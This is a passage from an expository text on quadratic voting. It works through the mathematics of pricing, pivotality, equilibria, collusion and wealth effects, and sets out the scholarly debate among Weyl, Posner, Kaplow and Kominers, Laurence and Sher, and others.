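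But the suggestion fails if the organizers announce that squared votes will decide the result. Voters then care about their influence on the new count, which is *x* = *v*². To get an influence of *x*, a voter needs √*x* votes, which cost (√*x*)³, or *x* to the power 1.5. Under that pricing rule, influence is proportional to the square of the voter's value. With one supporter at +7 and four opponents at −2 each, the supporter's influence is 49 and the opponents' combined influence is 16, so a proposal that should fail passes.

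The conversion replaces an error that favors the larger group with one that favors voters with stronger preferences. If the organizers tried to correct this new error by taking the square root of everyone's influence, they would be back to counting plain votes at a cubic price. Keeping the conversion secret would avoid the problem only until voters came to expect it.

By the same reasoning, the cost must be quadratic in a voter's influence on the result. If *v* votes cost *v*ᵃ and count as *v*ᵇ toward the result, an influence of *x* costs *x* to the power *a*/*b*. Influence is proportional to value only when *a*/*b* equals 2. Other prices are therefore equivalent to quadratic voting if the organizers adjust how votes count. A cubic price works if they count each person's votes to the power 1.5, and a flat price per vote works if they count the square root, which is how Hylland and Zeckhauser's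 points worked.

### The harm a voter does to others

Tideman and Plassmann derive the square separately, starting from the principle that people should pay for the harm their choices do to others. Suppose everyone reports how many credits a proposal is worth to them, for or against, and the side with the larger total wins. A supporter who reports *x* changes the result only if the others' total against the proposal exceeds their total for it by less than *x*. The others then lose that difference.

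Under a scheme Edward Clarke published in 1971, anyone who changes the result pays exactly this amount. The expected externality mechanism, developed in 1979, instead charges people the average harm that a report like theirs would do, whether or not their own report changes the result.

To calculate this average, suppose everyone else's net value is equally likely to be anywhere between −1,000 and +1,000 credits. The density, *f*, is the chance that it falls within any particular one-credit interval, which is 1 in 2,000. Someone who reports 100 credits in favor overrides the others when their net value lies between −100 and 0, which happens one time in twenty. The others then lose 50 credits on average, so the expected harm is 2.5 credits. Someone who reports 200 credits overrides them one time in ten, and they then lose 100 credits on average, so the expected harm is 10 credits. Doubling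 the report doubles both the chance of harm and its average size, so the expected harm quadruples.

In general, a person who reports *x* overrides the others with probability *fx* and costs them *x*/2 on average when this happens. The expected harm is

*fx* × *x*/2 = *fx*²/2

On a graph, this payment, *fx*²/2, is the area of a triangle with base *x* and height *fx*. A person who pays it does best by reporting their true value. Reporting *x* raises the chance of winning by *fx*, which is worth *fux* to someone with value *u*. The net gain, *fux* − *fx*²/2, is largest when *x* equals *u*. The density *f* plays the same part here as pivotality does in the marginal argument. Quadratic voting charges *v*² instead of *fv*²/2, so people buy votes in proportion to their values rather than reporting the values themselves.

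With this change, the organizers no longer have to know *f*, and the voters no longer have to agree with them about it. Tideman and Plassmann consider these requirements the main weakness of the expected externality mechanism.

Goeree and Zhang calculated the density *f* for a large electorate in which neither side is favored in advance. The sum of many independent values follows a bell curve, which is almost flat near its center across the range of one person's possible reports. With *N* other voters and a standard deviation of σ in their values, *f* is about 1/(σ√(2π*N*)). If there are 10,000 other voters and σ is 100 credits, a person with 100 credits at stake would pay about 0.2 credits. With four times as many voters, the charge would halve.

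Lalley and Weyl point out in the 2015 draft that the harm is no longer quadratic when one side starts with a clear advantage. Suppose values follow a bell curve with an average of +50 and a standard deviation of 100. The others probably favor the proposal by a wide margin, and a narrow margin is less likely than a slightly wider one. For an opponent, the density therefore rises with the size of the margin to override, at almost the same rate whatever the size of the electorate. Doubling the opponent's report from 100 to 200 credits would multiply the expected harm by 5.7 instead of 4.

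## Whether every voter faces the same chance of swinging the result

So far we have assumed that pivotality is fixed and the same for every voter. In a real vote, each voter's pivotality depends on how many votes others buy, and they choose how many to buy by judging their own pivotality.

Suppose 10,000 other people are voting on a proposal. Their values average zero and have a standard deviation of 100 credits, so a typical voter has about 100 credits at stake, for or against. If everyone believes that one more vote shifts the chance of winning by one percentage point, a person with 100 credits at stake buys half a vote. The sum of all these ballots follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 votes. One more vote changes the result only if the voter's side would otherwise lose by less than one vote, which happens 0.8 percent of the time. Everyone has overestimated that chance and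 would do better to buy fewer votes. The next table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

| Believed pivotality (percentage points) | Votes bought with 100 credits at stake | Standard deviation of the total | Actual pivotality (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 0.89 | 0.45 | 45 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 1.6 |

Voters' beliefs are correct only at 0.89 points. The voters are then in equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs.

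The same reasoning gives a formula. With *N* other voters and a standard deviation of σ in their values, ballots of *pu*/2 give the total a standard deviation of (*pσ*/2)√*N*. The height of a bell curve at its center is 1/√(2π) divided by its standard deviation. Setting *p* equal to that height gives

*p*² = 2/(σ√(2π*N*))

Pivotality therefore shrinks like *N* to the power −1/4, and in a group sixteen times as large everyone buys half as many votes.

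### Evenly balanced votes

Lalley and Weyl analyze the equilibrium for large groups. In their model, each voter's value comes independently from the same probability distribution. Voters know this distribution and their own value, but not anyone else's. The distribution is bounded, so nobody's stake can exceed some maximum, and values right up to the maximum are possible. The model also smooths the outcome, so a very narrow lead produces only part of a win. This is mainly for mathematical convenience, though a recount or coalition bargaining could have a similar effect in a close vote.

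When values average zero, they prove that votes are approximately proportional to values and shrink like *N* to the power −1/4, as in the calculation above. An average of exactly zero would be a coincidence in most decisions. It is more plausible in elections, where candidates may adjust their platforms until support is about even.

The proportion is only approximate because a voter's own purchases move the total away from a tie, which makes each further vote less likely to change the result. This effect is small in a town but large enough in a committee to make constant pivotality a poor assumption. In a town with 10,000 other voters, someone with 1,000 credits at stake buys about 4.5 votes, and the last is half a percent less likely to change the result than the first. A rough version of the same calculation for a committee with ten other members gives seven or eight votes for someone with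 300 credits at stake, with the last about a third less likely to change the result than the first.

### Votes in which one side is ahead

Suppose that the 10,000 voters' values average +10 credits instead of zero, and that no opponent can have more than 400 credits at stake. If people bought votes at the same rate as before, the proposal would lead by about 450 votes with a standard deviation of 45. A tie would practically never happen, so extra votes would be worthless and people would stop buying them.

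But purchases can't fall to zero either. If the lead were only five votes, any opponent with more than 25 credits at stake could buy the result for about 25 credits, and many would. To deter them, the lead settles at about 20 votes, because overturning it then costs 400 credits, the most any opponent could gain.

The 10,000 voters have 100,000 credits of net value between them and produce a lead of 20 votes, so they buy 0.0002 votes per credit at stake. Someone with 100 credits at stake buys 0.02 votes, compared with 0.45 in the balanced case. In a group ten times as large, the lead would still be 20 votes and each person would buy a tenth as many, so votes per person fall as 1/*N*.

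The rare opponent who tries to buy the result keeps pivotality above zero in this equilibrium. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. An opponent just short of the maximum stake buys about 0.08 votes, while one with a very slightly higher stake buys about 20. Pivotality is not constant for the extremist, because only the last few of those votes affect the result. The range of values that leads to this behavior is so narrow that a group contains an extremist with a probability of order 1/*N*, and two or more with a probability of order 1/*N*². When one does appear, the wrong side usually wins. In the example, the group would lose 100,000 credits of value, while the extremist would gain 400 and spend almost all of it on votes.

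Extremists appear in the model only if the smoothing is narrow enough. If a win phases in over a wide range of leads, the lead can settle at the edge of that range, and no voter finds it worthwhile to overturn the result alone.

To measure how well the group does, Lalley and Weyl use the *expected inefficiency*, which is 0 if the group always makes the utilitarian choice and 1 if it always makes the opposite one, with each decision weighted by the value at stake. They prove that it tends to zero as the group grows, whatever the average value. They also prove the 1/*N* probability of an extremist under the conditions just described. For balanced votes, the speed of improvement is a conjecture. They expect the inefficiency to fall like

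μ₃²/(16σ⁶*N*)

where μ₃ is the average of the cubes of the values, which is zero if the distribution is symmetric. If a quarter of the voters have values near +3 and the rest have values near −1, this comes to about 0.08/*N*, or less than a hundredth of one percent for 1,000 voters.

The upper limit on values affects how fast the inefficiency falls as voters are added. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, allows for distributions with "fat tails", in which a few people care enormously. In the main example, the chance that a person's stake exceeds a given amount falls with the cube of that amount. When one side is ahead, the inefficiency then falls like 1/√*N*, so a hundred times as many voters reduce it only tenfold. Weyl still estimates the inefficiency at only 0.058 percent for Proposition 8, the California marriage ballot. These calculations are approximate. Weyl offers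 no full proofs, and sorts the results into "claims", held with at least 90 percent confidence, and "conjectures", held with about 75 percent.

### Guarantees for groups of a given size

Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, derive a bound on how much a group of a given size, such as a club with 500 members, could lose. A proof that losses vanish in the limit doesn't provide such a bound. They study the mechanism of Eguia and colleagues, in which people cast votes for or against each option and the votes set the odds of a lottery. With two options, a lead of one vote gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lead of five votes, 148 to 1. They assume that voters know one another's values and that each option is worth zero or more to everyone.

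Under these rules, pivotality is exactly the same for all voters in equilibrium. If the two options have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, a small addition to the first option's votes raises its chance of winning at a rate of *p*₁*p*₂, whoever casts them. Votes are therefore exactly proportional to value, and the better option is always more likely to win. The group loses value only because the lottery sometimes picks the worse option.

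The *price of anarchy* is the total value the group can expect in its worst equilibrium, as a fraction of what the best option would provide. Monroe and Waggoner prove that with two options it is at least

1 − (2/*T*)^(2/5)

and never below one half. Here *T* is the best option's total value divided by the largest value that any one person attaches to either option. Since nobody can contribute more than that largest value, a *T* of 1,000 requires at least 1,000 people.

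| *T* | Guaranteed share of the best option's value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 96.7% |

The guarantee of one half is no better than that of a coin toss, which would also secure half of the best option's value on average. For more than two options, Monroe and Waggoner prove a bound of one divided by the number of options, which a random draw would also meet.

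The bounds describe the worst case, and the equilibrium is often much better. If one option's total exceeds the other's by 100 times the largest individual value, a second bound guarantees the better option at least an 88 percent chance of winning. Solving the equilibrium condition directly gives 98 percent. However, the organizers need some idea of the largest individual value to set the price. Multiplying all prices by a constant was harmless in the simple argument, but here it changes how many votes people buy and therefore how decisive the lottery is.

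### Voters who do not know which side is ahead

In Lalley and Weyl's model, voters know the distribution of values, so in a large group they know which side is almost certainly ahead. Real voters often don't know this, and their own preferences affect their guesses. Someone who opposes a proposal has one piece of evidence, their own opinion, that others oppose it too.

Suppose the share of supporters could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every share equally likely in advance. Each supporter has 4 credits at stake and each opponent has 1, so the proposal should pass if more than 20 percent of people support it. After taking their own preference into account, supporters consider a share of *s* likely in proportion to *s*, and opponents consider it likely in proportion to 1 − *s*. People buy votes in proportion to their value multiplied by how likely they think a tie is. The two sides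 therefore tie at the share where

4*s* × *s* = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)

which is one third. At that share, opponents think a tie is twice as likely as supporters do, and they buy twice as many votes per credit at stake. The proposal fails whenever support lies between 20 and 33 percent, although it should pass.

Weyl expects this *Bayesian underdog effect* to help whichever side had the lower expected total value. The damage is limited because a side that gained too much would no longer be the underdog. In the example, the expected inefficiency is 2.6 percent, compared with 13 percent for majority voting. Weyl finds an inefficiency of at most 5 percent in all the cases examined, including 4 percent for a version of Proposition 8, where majority voting has 47 percent. Majority voting does better in some cases. If values are spread symmetrically around an unknown average, the majority is always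 right in a large group, while quadratic voting can have an inefficiency of up to 2.2 percent. All these figures assume that close results occur only near a single tipping point, a conjecture Weyl bases on studies of ordinary elections.

### Voters who misjudge their influence

Overestimating the chance of swinging the result causes problems when some people do it more than others. An error that everyone shares does no harm, as the case of Dina, Emil and Farah showed.

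Weyl considers voters whose estimates contain random errors unrelated to their values. If one side is well ahead, the errors largely average out in a big group. In a balanced vote they do not, because the net value and the net error both grow with the square root of the number of voters. The expected inefficiency then approaches

1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + *s*²))

where *s* is the standard deviation of the errors as a fraction of the correct estimate. It is 5 percent if *s* is one half and 15 percent if *s* is 1. Majority voting has an inefficiency of about 10 percent when values follow a bell curve, so quadratic voting loses its advantage once *s* exceeds about 0.76. (Weyl gives the threshold as 57 percent, which is the square of this number.) If people differ more in how much they care, voters can make larger errors before majority voting becomes the better method.

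Errors that correlate with a voter's side of the question are more serious, because adding voters doesn't remove them. Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, imagine a spending project whose beneficiaries think one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, while taxpayers think the chance is two in a million. The taxpayers buy twice as many votes per dollar at stake and defeat any project whose benefits are less than twice its costs. Both estimates are so small that no ordinary voter could tell which is right. Goodman and Porter expect such gaps to be common, since people get much of their political information from organized groups, and a group can exaggerate how close the vote is to rouse its members.

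Weyl accepts that errors correlated with values would cause lasting inefficiency, but doesn't consider such errors particularly realistic. Much of the dispute over the money version is about whether they are. Campaigns already tell their supporters that every vote counts, and under quadratic voting the better-funded campaign could get its supporters to buy more votes by making that message more convincing. Goodman and Porter's account of large public elections is more plausible, though they don't measure how far the two sides' estimates would differ.

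Pivotality can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with error. Kaplow and Kominers cite estimates for the 2008 American presidential election, in which one vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result in a handful of states and less than a 1 in a billion chance in several others. If voters bought votes for such an election and their pivotality differed this much, people in the closest states would buy at least a hundred times as many as equally concerned people in the safest ones. The premise requires a single count in which every vote carries the same weight. (It can also fail between issues, which matters when voters divide a budget among them.)

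### Votes cast for other reasons

If some voters round their payments up to a dollar, as Kaplow and Kominers expect, even a minority of them could dominate the count. In one of their examples, a million people vote, and 250,000 of them, chosen at random, buy one vote each. The other 750,000 follow the formula. Each of these has $10,000 at stake and, with so many votes already cast, does best to buy about 0.04 votes. Together they cast 30,000 votes, so the quarter of the electorate that rounds up casts almost 90 percent of the total. Replacing a tenth of the formula-followers with people who have $100,000 at stake raises the group's combined votes only to 57,000. The outcome would be close to that of an ordinary election in which a random quarter of the people voted. Kaplow and Kominers call the example a conjecture because they have not solved for the equilibrium.

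Voters who understand that votes express intensity might still make their spending, rather than their votes, proportional to it. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that someone who cares ten times as much may spend $100 instead of $10, which buys 10 votes instead of 3.2. Votes would then rise with the square root of intensity, as they would under a cubic price, and the supporter with a value of +9 would again lose to four opponents at −2.

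In *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (2020, revised January 2026), Kaplow and Kominers go further and model large elections in which a voter's chance of swinging the result plays no part. In their model, low turnout is harmless as long as the people who vote resemble those who don't.

Weyl is more optimistic about voters who enjoy expressing a preference. If the pleasure of casting each vote is proportional to how much the voter cares, apart from random differences between people, votes remain roughly proportional to values. Such voters also keep buying votes in a lopsided contest, which makes extremists rarer. If 10,000 people each bought one vote and split 60 to 40, one side would lead by 2,000 votes, and a lone opponent would have to spend 4 million credits to cancel that lead. Canceling a lead of 20 votes would take only 400 credits. Weyl estimates that expressive voting makes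 quadratic voting converge on the right choice faster when one side is ahead.

This reply answers the worry about extremists better than it answers Kaplow and Kominers. If everyone buys one vote, they deter extremists very effectively, but their votes no longer show how strongly each person feels, which quadratic voting is meant to record. The reply works only if expressive purchases rise in step with value, which Weyl's model assumes. Laboratory and field studies of how people decide how many votes to buy are therefore more relevant than further equilibrium analysis.

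### Splitting votes among several people

Farah could halve the cost of her ten votes by having a friend cast five of them. In general, *V* votes spread evenly over *M* people cost *V*²/*M* credits in total, so ten people could cast the same ten votes for 10 credits.

Colluders also have a reason to buy more votes. If the *M* members of a group have a combined value of *U* and act in their common interest, each buys *pU*/2 votes. The whole group would have bought only that many if its members had acted separately, so its total is *M* times as large as it should be. The same is true of one person who votes under *M* false identities.

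Goodman and Porter give an example in which 200 people would each lose $1.01 from a proposal, one person would gain $100, and three others would gain $1 each. Everyone believes that a vote has a 1 in 25 chance of being decisive. Acting alone, the opponents buy 4.04 votes and the supporters 2.06, so the proposal fails, as it should. If the main supporter's $4 is instead split equally among the four supporters, it buys four votes. Goodman and Porter add the three minor supporters' original votes to get 4.06, enough to win. But those votes would cost more once each person already had one, so the true total is 4.0006 and the proposal still narrowly fails. If the four acted in their common interest, however, each would take into account their combined gain of $103 and buy 2.06 votes. The proposal would then pass by 8.24 votes to 4.04, even though its opponents would lose $202, almost twice what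 its supporters would gain.

Lopsided votes are the most vulnerable to collusion. In the earlier example with a lead of 20 votes, a single opponent needed 400 credits at stake to consider overturning it. Two opponents with 150 credits each at stake can overturn it by each buying slightly more than ten votes for just over 100 credits. A group of 10,000 people with such varied values would contain many such pairs. Weyl concedes that if values are bounded and nobody suspects collusion, even a fixed number of colluders may prevent the inefficiency from vanishing as the electorate grows.

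### The defenders' replies

One reply is that colluders have reason to break their word. In a balanced vote, someone who agreed to buy ten votes instead of five could secretly buy only five and be 25 credits better off, because a voter's loss is the square of the distance from their own best number. The gain from cheating grows with the number of extra votes promised. This protection against collusion is weaker in a lopsided vote. Once one of the two opponents has bought ten votes, the other can swing the result for about 100 credits and gain 150, and so is better off keeping the promise.

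For lopsided votes, Weyl relies more on how other voters react. Voters who suspect a conspiracy will expect a closer result and buy more votes, which raises the lead the conspirators must overturn. The public needs few extra credits to do this. Deterring the most intense possible pair of opponents, who have 800 credits at stake between them, takes a lead of 40 votes. To produce that lead, someone with 100 credits at stake would have to buy 0.04 votes instead of 0.02, raising their payment from 0.0004 credits to 0.0016.

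Weyl estimates how large a conspiracy would have to be to do serious harm in an electorate the size of California's. He uses the fat-tailed distribution described earlier and assumes that the colluders are the people with the most intense preferences on one side.

| Situation | Size needed for serious harm |
|---|---|
| Members keep their word and nobody else suspects | 3 to 7 people |
| One side is ahead, and members break their word when it pays | nearly 100 people |
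| One side is ahead, and other voters know that collusion may occur | about 1,000 people |
| One person uses false identities and nobody suspects | 12 to 24 identities |
| One side is ahead, and other voters expect the fraud | hundreds of thousands of identities |

With 100 colluders and a suspicious public, the inefficiency for Proposition 8 would rise from 0.058 percent to about 0.5 percent. Weyl argues that larger conspiracies would be hard to hide, especially if the law banned them and rewarded informers. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* cites this work as proof that only large coalitions can do much harm, a stronger claim than Weyl makes, since he calls his results heuristic.

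*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* describes a different kind of collusion, in which the vote totals stay the same and no member pays more than before. Suppose five people plan to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on a question, which sum to 3 and cost 157 credits. If they cancel opposing votes and cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the sum is still 3 but the cost falls to 5. People who care about different questions can also trade votes. If one person plans to cast ten votes on one question and another plans to cast ten on a second, each can cast five on both and pay 50 credits instead of 100. Neither arrangement changes a result by itself, but the lower price gives the participants a reason to buy more votes.

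The usual remedy for collusion is a ballot so secret that voters cannot prove how they voted. People who make a deal then cannot check whether their partners kept to it, and vote buyers cannot check how the sellers voted. Secrecy works best against deals between strangers, because spouses, colleagues and members of the same church often keep promises that nobody can verify. Kaplow and Kominers also point out that people who identify with a group may vote for its benefit without any deal. Such loyalty has much the same effect as collusion, and the temptation to cheat does not weaken it.

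The replies also depend on how the other voters behave. Weyl's suspicious public has to notice the threat and recalculate its chance of swinging the result, and Kaplow and Kominers doubt that voters would reason this way. Suppose that 250,000 people buy one vote each out of habit and split 55 to 45. One person would have to pay $625 million to cancel the lead of 25,000 votes. A thousand committed people could do it by buying 25 votes each, paying $625 per person.

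## What the votes measure: relative intensity, in units of the currency

Even if every premise of the argument holds, a ballot does not show how much its voter has at stake, because it records her votes *v* but not *p*, the amount by which she believes one more vote raises her chance of winning. Since *v* = *pu*/2, her value is *u* = 2*v*/*p*. Farah's ten votes therefore reflect an intensity of 2,000 credits if her *p* is one percentage point, and 20,000 credits if it is a tenth of a point.

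Dividing one ballot by another removes the unknown, as long as *p* is the same for both voters:

*v*₁/*v*₂ = (*pu*₁/2)/(*pu*₂/2) = *u*₁/*u*₂

Farah's ten votes and Emil's five therefore show that she has twice as many credits at stake, whatever *p* is. The sign of the vote total shows which side has more at stake, but a lead of three votes could stand for 600 credits or 6,000, depending on *p*.

Organizers could estimate *p* from the closeness of the vote and convert votes into credits, but the conversion would be right only if the voters had made the same estimate. Comparing votes on two separate decisions is risky for the same reason. In the town with 10,000 other voters, someone with 100 credits at stake buys 0.45 votes when the sides are evenly split and 0.02 when one side is ahead. Residents would seem to care more than twenty times as much about the evenly split question, even if they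 had equal stakes in both.

### Multiplying the price by a constant

Multiplying the quadratic price by a constant *k* divides everyone's votes by *k* if pivotality stays the same, so the ratios and the winner do not change. But pivotality rises when everyone buys fewer votes. If only the sign of the total decides the result, the new rule is the old one with the votes relabeled, because *kv*² = (√*k* · *v*)². Once voters have adjusted, they spend what they spent before and hold 1/√*k* times as many votes. Quadrupling the price then halves everyone's votes without changing the ratios or the winner.

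With whole votes, the constant does matter. The next table keeps the three voters' marginal benefits at 4, 10 and 20 credits.

| *k* | Fractional votes (Dina, Emil, Farah) | Whole votes | Result with whole votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 10 | 2, 5, 10 | fails, 7 to 10 |
| 3 | 0.67, 1.67, 3.33 | 1, 2, 3 | tie, 3 to 3 |
| 7 | 0.29, 0.71, 1.43 | 0, 1, 1 | tie, 1 to 1 |
| 25 | 0.08, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | nobody votes |

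As votes become more expensive, rounding first distorts the ratios, then reduces the mildest voter's votes to zero, and finally does the same to everyone's. At a hundredth of the original price, the three would buy 200, 500 and 1,000 votes, and a rounding error of half a vote would hardly matter.

### Comparing questions and comparing people

Votes are most informative about one person's priorities. If Emil casts five votes on a park and ten on a library, the library is worth twice as many credits to him as the park. A credit means the same to him on both questions, so the comparison requires only that he think a vote is equally likely to change either outcome. If he thought a vote on the library was twice as likely to do so, he would cast the same five and ten votes when the park and the library were worth the same to him.

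A comparison between two people requires more, because a credit may not mean the same to both of them. Let *g* be the gain in well-being that a voter gets from winning, and *m* the well-being that the voter gets from one more credit. The voter chooses the number of votes that makes

*pgv* − *mv*²

as large as possible, which gives *v* = *pg*/(2*m*). The value *u* in the earlier formulas is thus *g*/*m*, the gain in well-being converted into credits. If someone feels everything ten times as strongly, including the loss of a credit, both *g* and *m* are ten times as large and the number of votes does not change.

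Suppose we could measure well-being in points, and compare Emil with three other people when *p* is one percentage point.

| Voter | Points from winning | Points from one credit | Value in credits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Hana | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Ivan | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Jun | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 50 |

Hana has ten times as much well-being at stake as Emil but casts the same ballot. Ivan and Jun also vote alike, although Ivan cares a lot about the outcome and Jun just places little value on credits. The ballots therefore rank people's stakes only in credits and don't measure anyone's well-being in absolute terms.

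*Ordinal* information shows which option a person prefers, and *cardinal* information also shows by how much. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) explains that majority voting adds up ordinal preferences, while a utilitarian adds up cardinal utilities that are comparable between people. Quadratic voting falls between the two. Its totals reflect how much people would give up, measured in credits, but treating one person's credit as equal to another's requires a further assumption.

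### The fair-distribution premise

Suppose two people like Emil support a proposal and Hana opposes it. Their values sum to +1,000 credits, so the proposal passes, even though the supporters gain 2,000 points of well-being in total and Hana loses 10,000. The outcome with the largest total willingness to pay is best for society only if a credit is worth the same amount of well-being to everyone.

This equality depends on Lalley and Weyl's premise that credits are fairly distributed, for example by equal division. But they define fairness by its result, "in the sense that" maximizing total value in credits is the social optimum, which makes the premise stronger than it sounds. Emil and Hana could hold equal numbers of credits, with no reason to envy each other's holding, and the option with the higher total value in credits would still produce less total well-being.

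A defender could answer that nobody can check whether Hana feels ten times as strongly as Emil, so a society might count everyone's credits equally as a matter of equal treatment. That is reasonable, and people reason similarly when they give everyone a single vote. But the winning outcome is then best by a standard the society has chosen, rather than by a measurement of who gains most.

The premise is much harder to defend for money, because almost everyone agrees that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Lalley and Weyl concede that using real money may be unjust, given how unequal wealth is in most societies.

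### How much wealth matters

Eguia and Xefteris quantify this by assuming logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money. In 2019, American household income was $28,000 at the 20th percentile and $142,000 at the 80th. If two households with these incomes would gain the same well-being from an outcome, the richer one is willing to pay 142/28, or about 5, times as much for it. Under a quadratic price, the richer household therefore has about 5 times the influence and pays about 26 times as much for its votes.

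If the price is the fourth power of the votes, influence is proportional to the cube root of willingness to pay, and the richer household has only 1.7 times the influence of the poorer one. But the fourth power shrinks differences in willingness to pay whatever their source. If two households had the same income but one cared five times as much, that one would also have only 1.7 times the influence. No choice of power can remove the effect of wealth and keep the effect of caring, because votes depend only on the ratio *g*/*m*.

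The factor of five assumes logarithmic utility, under which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. If that value fell with the square of income, the richer household would have 26 times the influence under quadratic voting, and if it fell with the square root, 2.3 times. The gap can appear even when everyone can afford their votes. In Eguia and Xefteris's model, payments shrink toward zero as the group grows, but a cent is still worth more to the poorer household.

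Climate economists face the same choice when they calculate the best worldwide carbon price. Some use Negishi weights, which count an extra dollar equally whether it goes to a rich region or a poor one. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) finds that this method behaves like "one dollar, one vote", while a utilitarian calculation behaves approximately like "one person, one vote". Quadratic voting with money is like the Negishi method because, under logarithmic utility, people with the same well-being at stake buy votes in proportion to their incomes.

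Whether this changes the outcome depends on how opinions correlate with wealth, as Ben Laurence and Itai Sher argued in a 2017 critique of quadratic voting. *Impartiality and democracy* (Jeffers 2022) quotes the critique's central claim, that there is "a systematic divergence between utility and willingness to pay". If rich and poor hold the same mix of views with the same strength, the extra votes of the rich favor the same outcome as the votes of the poor, and quadratic voting still makes the utilitarian choice. If the two groups oppose each other, quadratic voting may do worse than majority voting.

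A hypothetical town has 80 households with incomes of $28,000 and 20 with incomes of $142,000. A proposal would lower each richer household's well-being by one unit and benefit each poorer household. Votes in the last column are scaled so that a poorer household with one unit at stake casts 1.

| Gain per poorer household | Net well-being | Majority voting | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | passes, 80 to 20 | fails, 16 to 101 |
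| 1 | +60 | passes, 80 to 20 | fails, 80 to 101 |
| 1.5 | +100 | passes, 80 to 20 | passes, 120 to 101 |

Majority voting gives the wrong result when the gain is below 0.25, and quadratic voting gives the wrong result when it is between 0.25 and about 1.27. In the middle row, everyone has the same amount at stake and four households in five support the proposal, but it fails under quadratic voting.

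Posner and Weyl reply that the rich are often on both sides of an issue, which would make the case in the middle row rare. But they also cite contrary evidence that the wealthiest Americans tend to be on the same side. Settling the comparison with majority voting requires knowing how often ballot questions divide people by wealth.

### Other replies about wealth

Posner and Weyl argue that the rich could not use quadratic voting to take money from the poor, because the rich would not pay more than a dollar to gain a dollar. In their example, a scheme takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the richest 1 percent. They suppose that each rich person buys seven votes and each poor person half a vote, so for every hundred people the scheme loses by 25 votes to 7. But if everyone had the same pivotality *p*, each rich person would buy fifty times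 as many votes as each poor person, not fourteen times as many. The poor outnumber the rich by fifty to one, so the vote would be a tie.

A scheme that moved money from rich to poor would also tie. Laurence and Sher object that quadratic voting therefore gives no weight to who receives the money, although a dollar does more good for a poor household. Posner and Weyl expect voters to support redistribution anyway, partly as insurance against becoming poor and partly out of concern for others. Laurence and Sher answer that people buy insurance only against risks they still face, which excludes the risk of being born poor.

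The rising price protects better against a single very rich voter. If a thousand poor people spend $1 each on one vote, a rich person has to spend more than $1 million to outvote them. Posner and Weyl calculate that Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire and former Italian prime minister, could have bought 50,000 votes with €2.5 billion, less than 0.2 percent of the votes in a general election. This comparison assumes ordinary Italians would buy about one vote each. If 25 million people bought 0.005 votes each, as in Kaplow and Kominers's example, they would cast only 125,000 votes. The rising price also does little against a wealthy group, since a hundred people could match the thousand poor voters by spending $100 each.

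Posner and Weyl add that the rich would have to pay for their influence, and that the refund would pass their money to people who need it more. This could be worth something to the poor in a small group, but it is worth almost nothing in a large election, where a voter who follows the formula with $10,000 at stake may pay a small fraction of a cent. The richer household still has five times the influence, even when the payments are that small.

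Another remedy is to charge people according to their means. Eguia and Xefteris note that dividing each voter's price by how much a dollar is worth to them would cancel the effect of wealth. Under logarithmic utility, this means multiplying the price by income. If one vote cost a thousandth of a percent of annual income, the poorer household would pay 28 cents for it and the richer one $1.42, and two votes would cost each household four times as much. Posner and Weyl suggest a similar rule based on taxable income. But the organizers would have to decide how much less a dollar matters to the rich, which Laurence and Sher regard as largely an ethical judgment.

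Eguia and Xefteris also mention hybrid systems in which bought votes count only if neither side has a large enough majority of people. If three quarters of the households could decide the matter outright, the proposal in the middle row would pass, as it should, but so would the one in the top row, which should fail.

### Equal opportunity to influence the result

Laurence and Sher's second objection does not depend on measuring anyone's well-being. They hold that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions. People can have this equal opportunity and still cast different numbers of votes. If two people have the same wealth and one buys more votes because she cares more, the other could have done the same at the same sacrifice. But if one of them is much richer, their opportunities are unequal, even on questions where rich and poor agree and the outcome is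 right.

Posner and Weyl compare quadratic voting with current politics, where wealthy people already buy influence through lobbying and campaign spending. They expect quadratic voting to weaken this influence, because campaigns would gain little from persuading people who hardly care and so buy few votes. Laurence and Sher want evidence for this prediction. They also consider an advantage written into the voting rules worse than a similar informal one, because it signals that the society doesn't care about giving everyone an equal say. Posner and Weyl's comparison could justify quadratic voting as an improvement on a particular political system, but it does not meet the demand for equal opportunity.

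The two sides come closest to agreeing on the fixed-budget version as a remedy. Posner and Weyl offer it to readers who reject their other arguments, and Laurence and Sher call it promising. Jeffers argues that it avoids the equality objection entirely, because people give up influence on one question to gain it on another instead of exchanging money for influence.

Jeffers has a different worry, that credits encourage people to vote on questions that affect them personally rather than on questions they could judge impartially. A smoker might have a well-considered opinion on abolishing cash bail but spend every credit on opposing a cigarette tax. The count would accurately reflect that the tax mattered more to the smoker, but it would not include the smoker's judgment about bail.

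A credit can be worth more to a person who cares about ten questions on the ballot than to a person who cares about one, even if both receive the same number of credits. Equal credits therefore also leave part of the fair-distribution premise unproved.

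## A fixed budget of credits that can buy nothing else

Suppose every voter receives 100 credits for a ballot with several yes-or-no questions, and any credits left at the end are worthless. In the money version, voters stop buying when the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, because they can use the money for something else. With credits, they gain nothing by stopping early, so anyone with a preference on at least one question spends the whole budget and decides only how to divide it among the questions.

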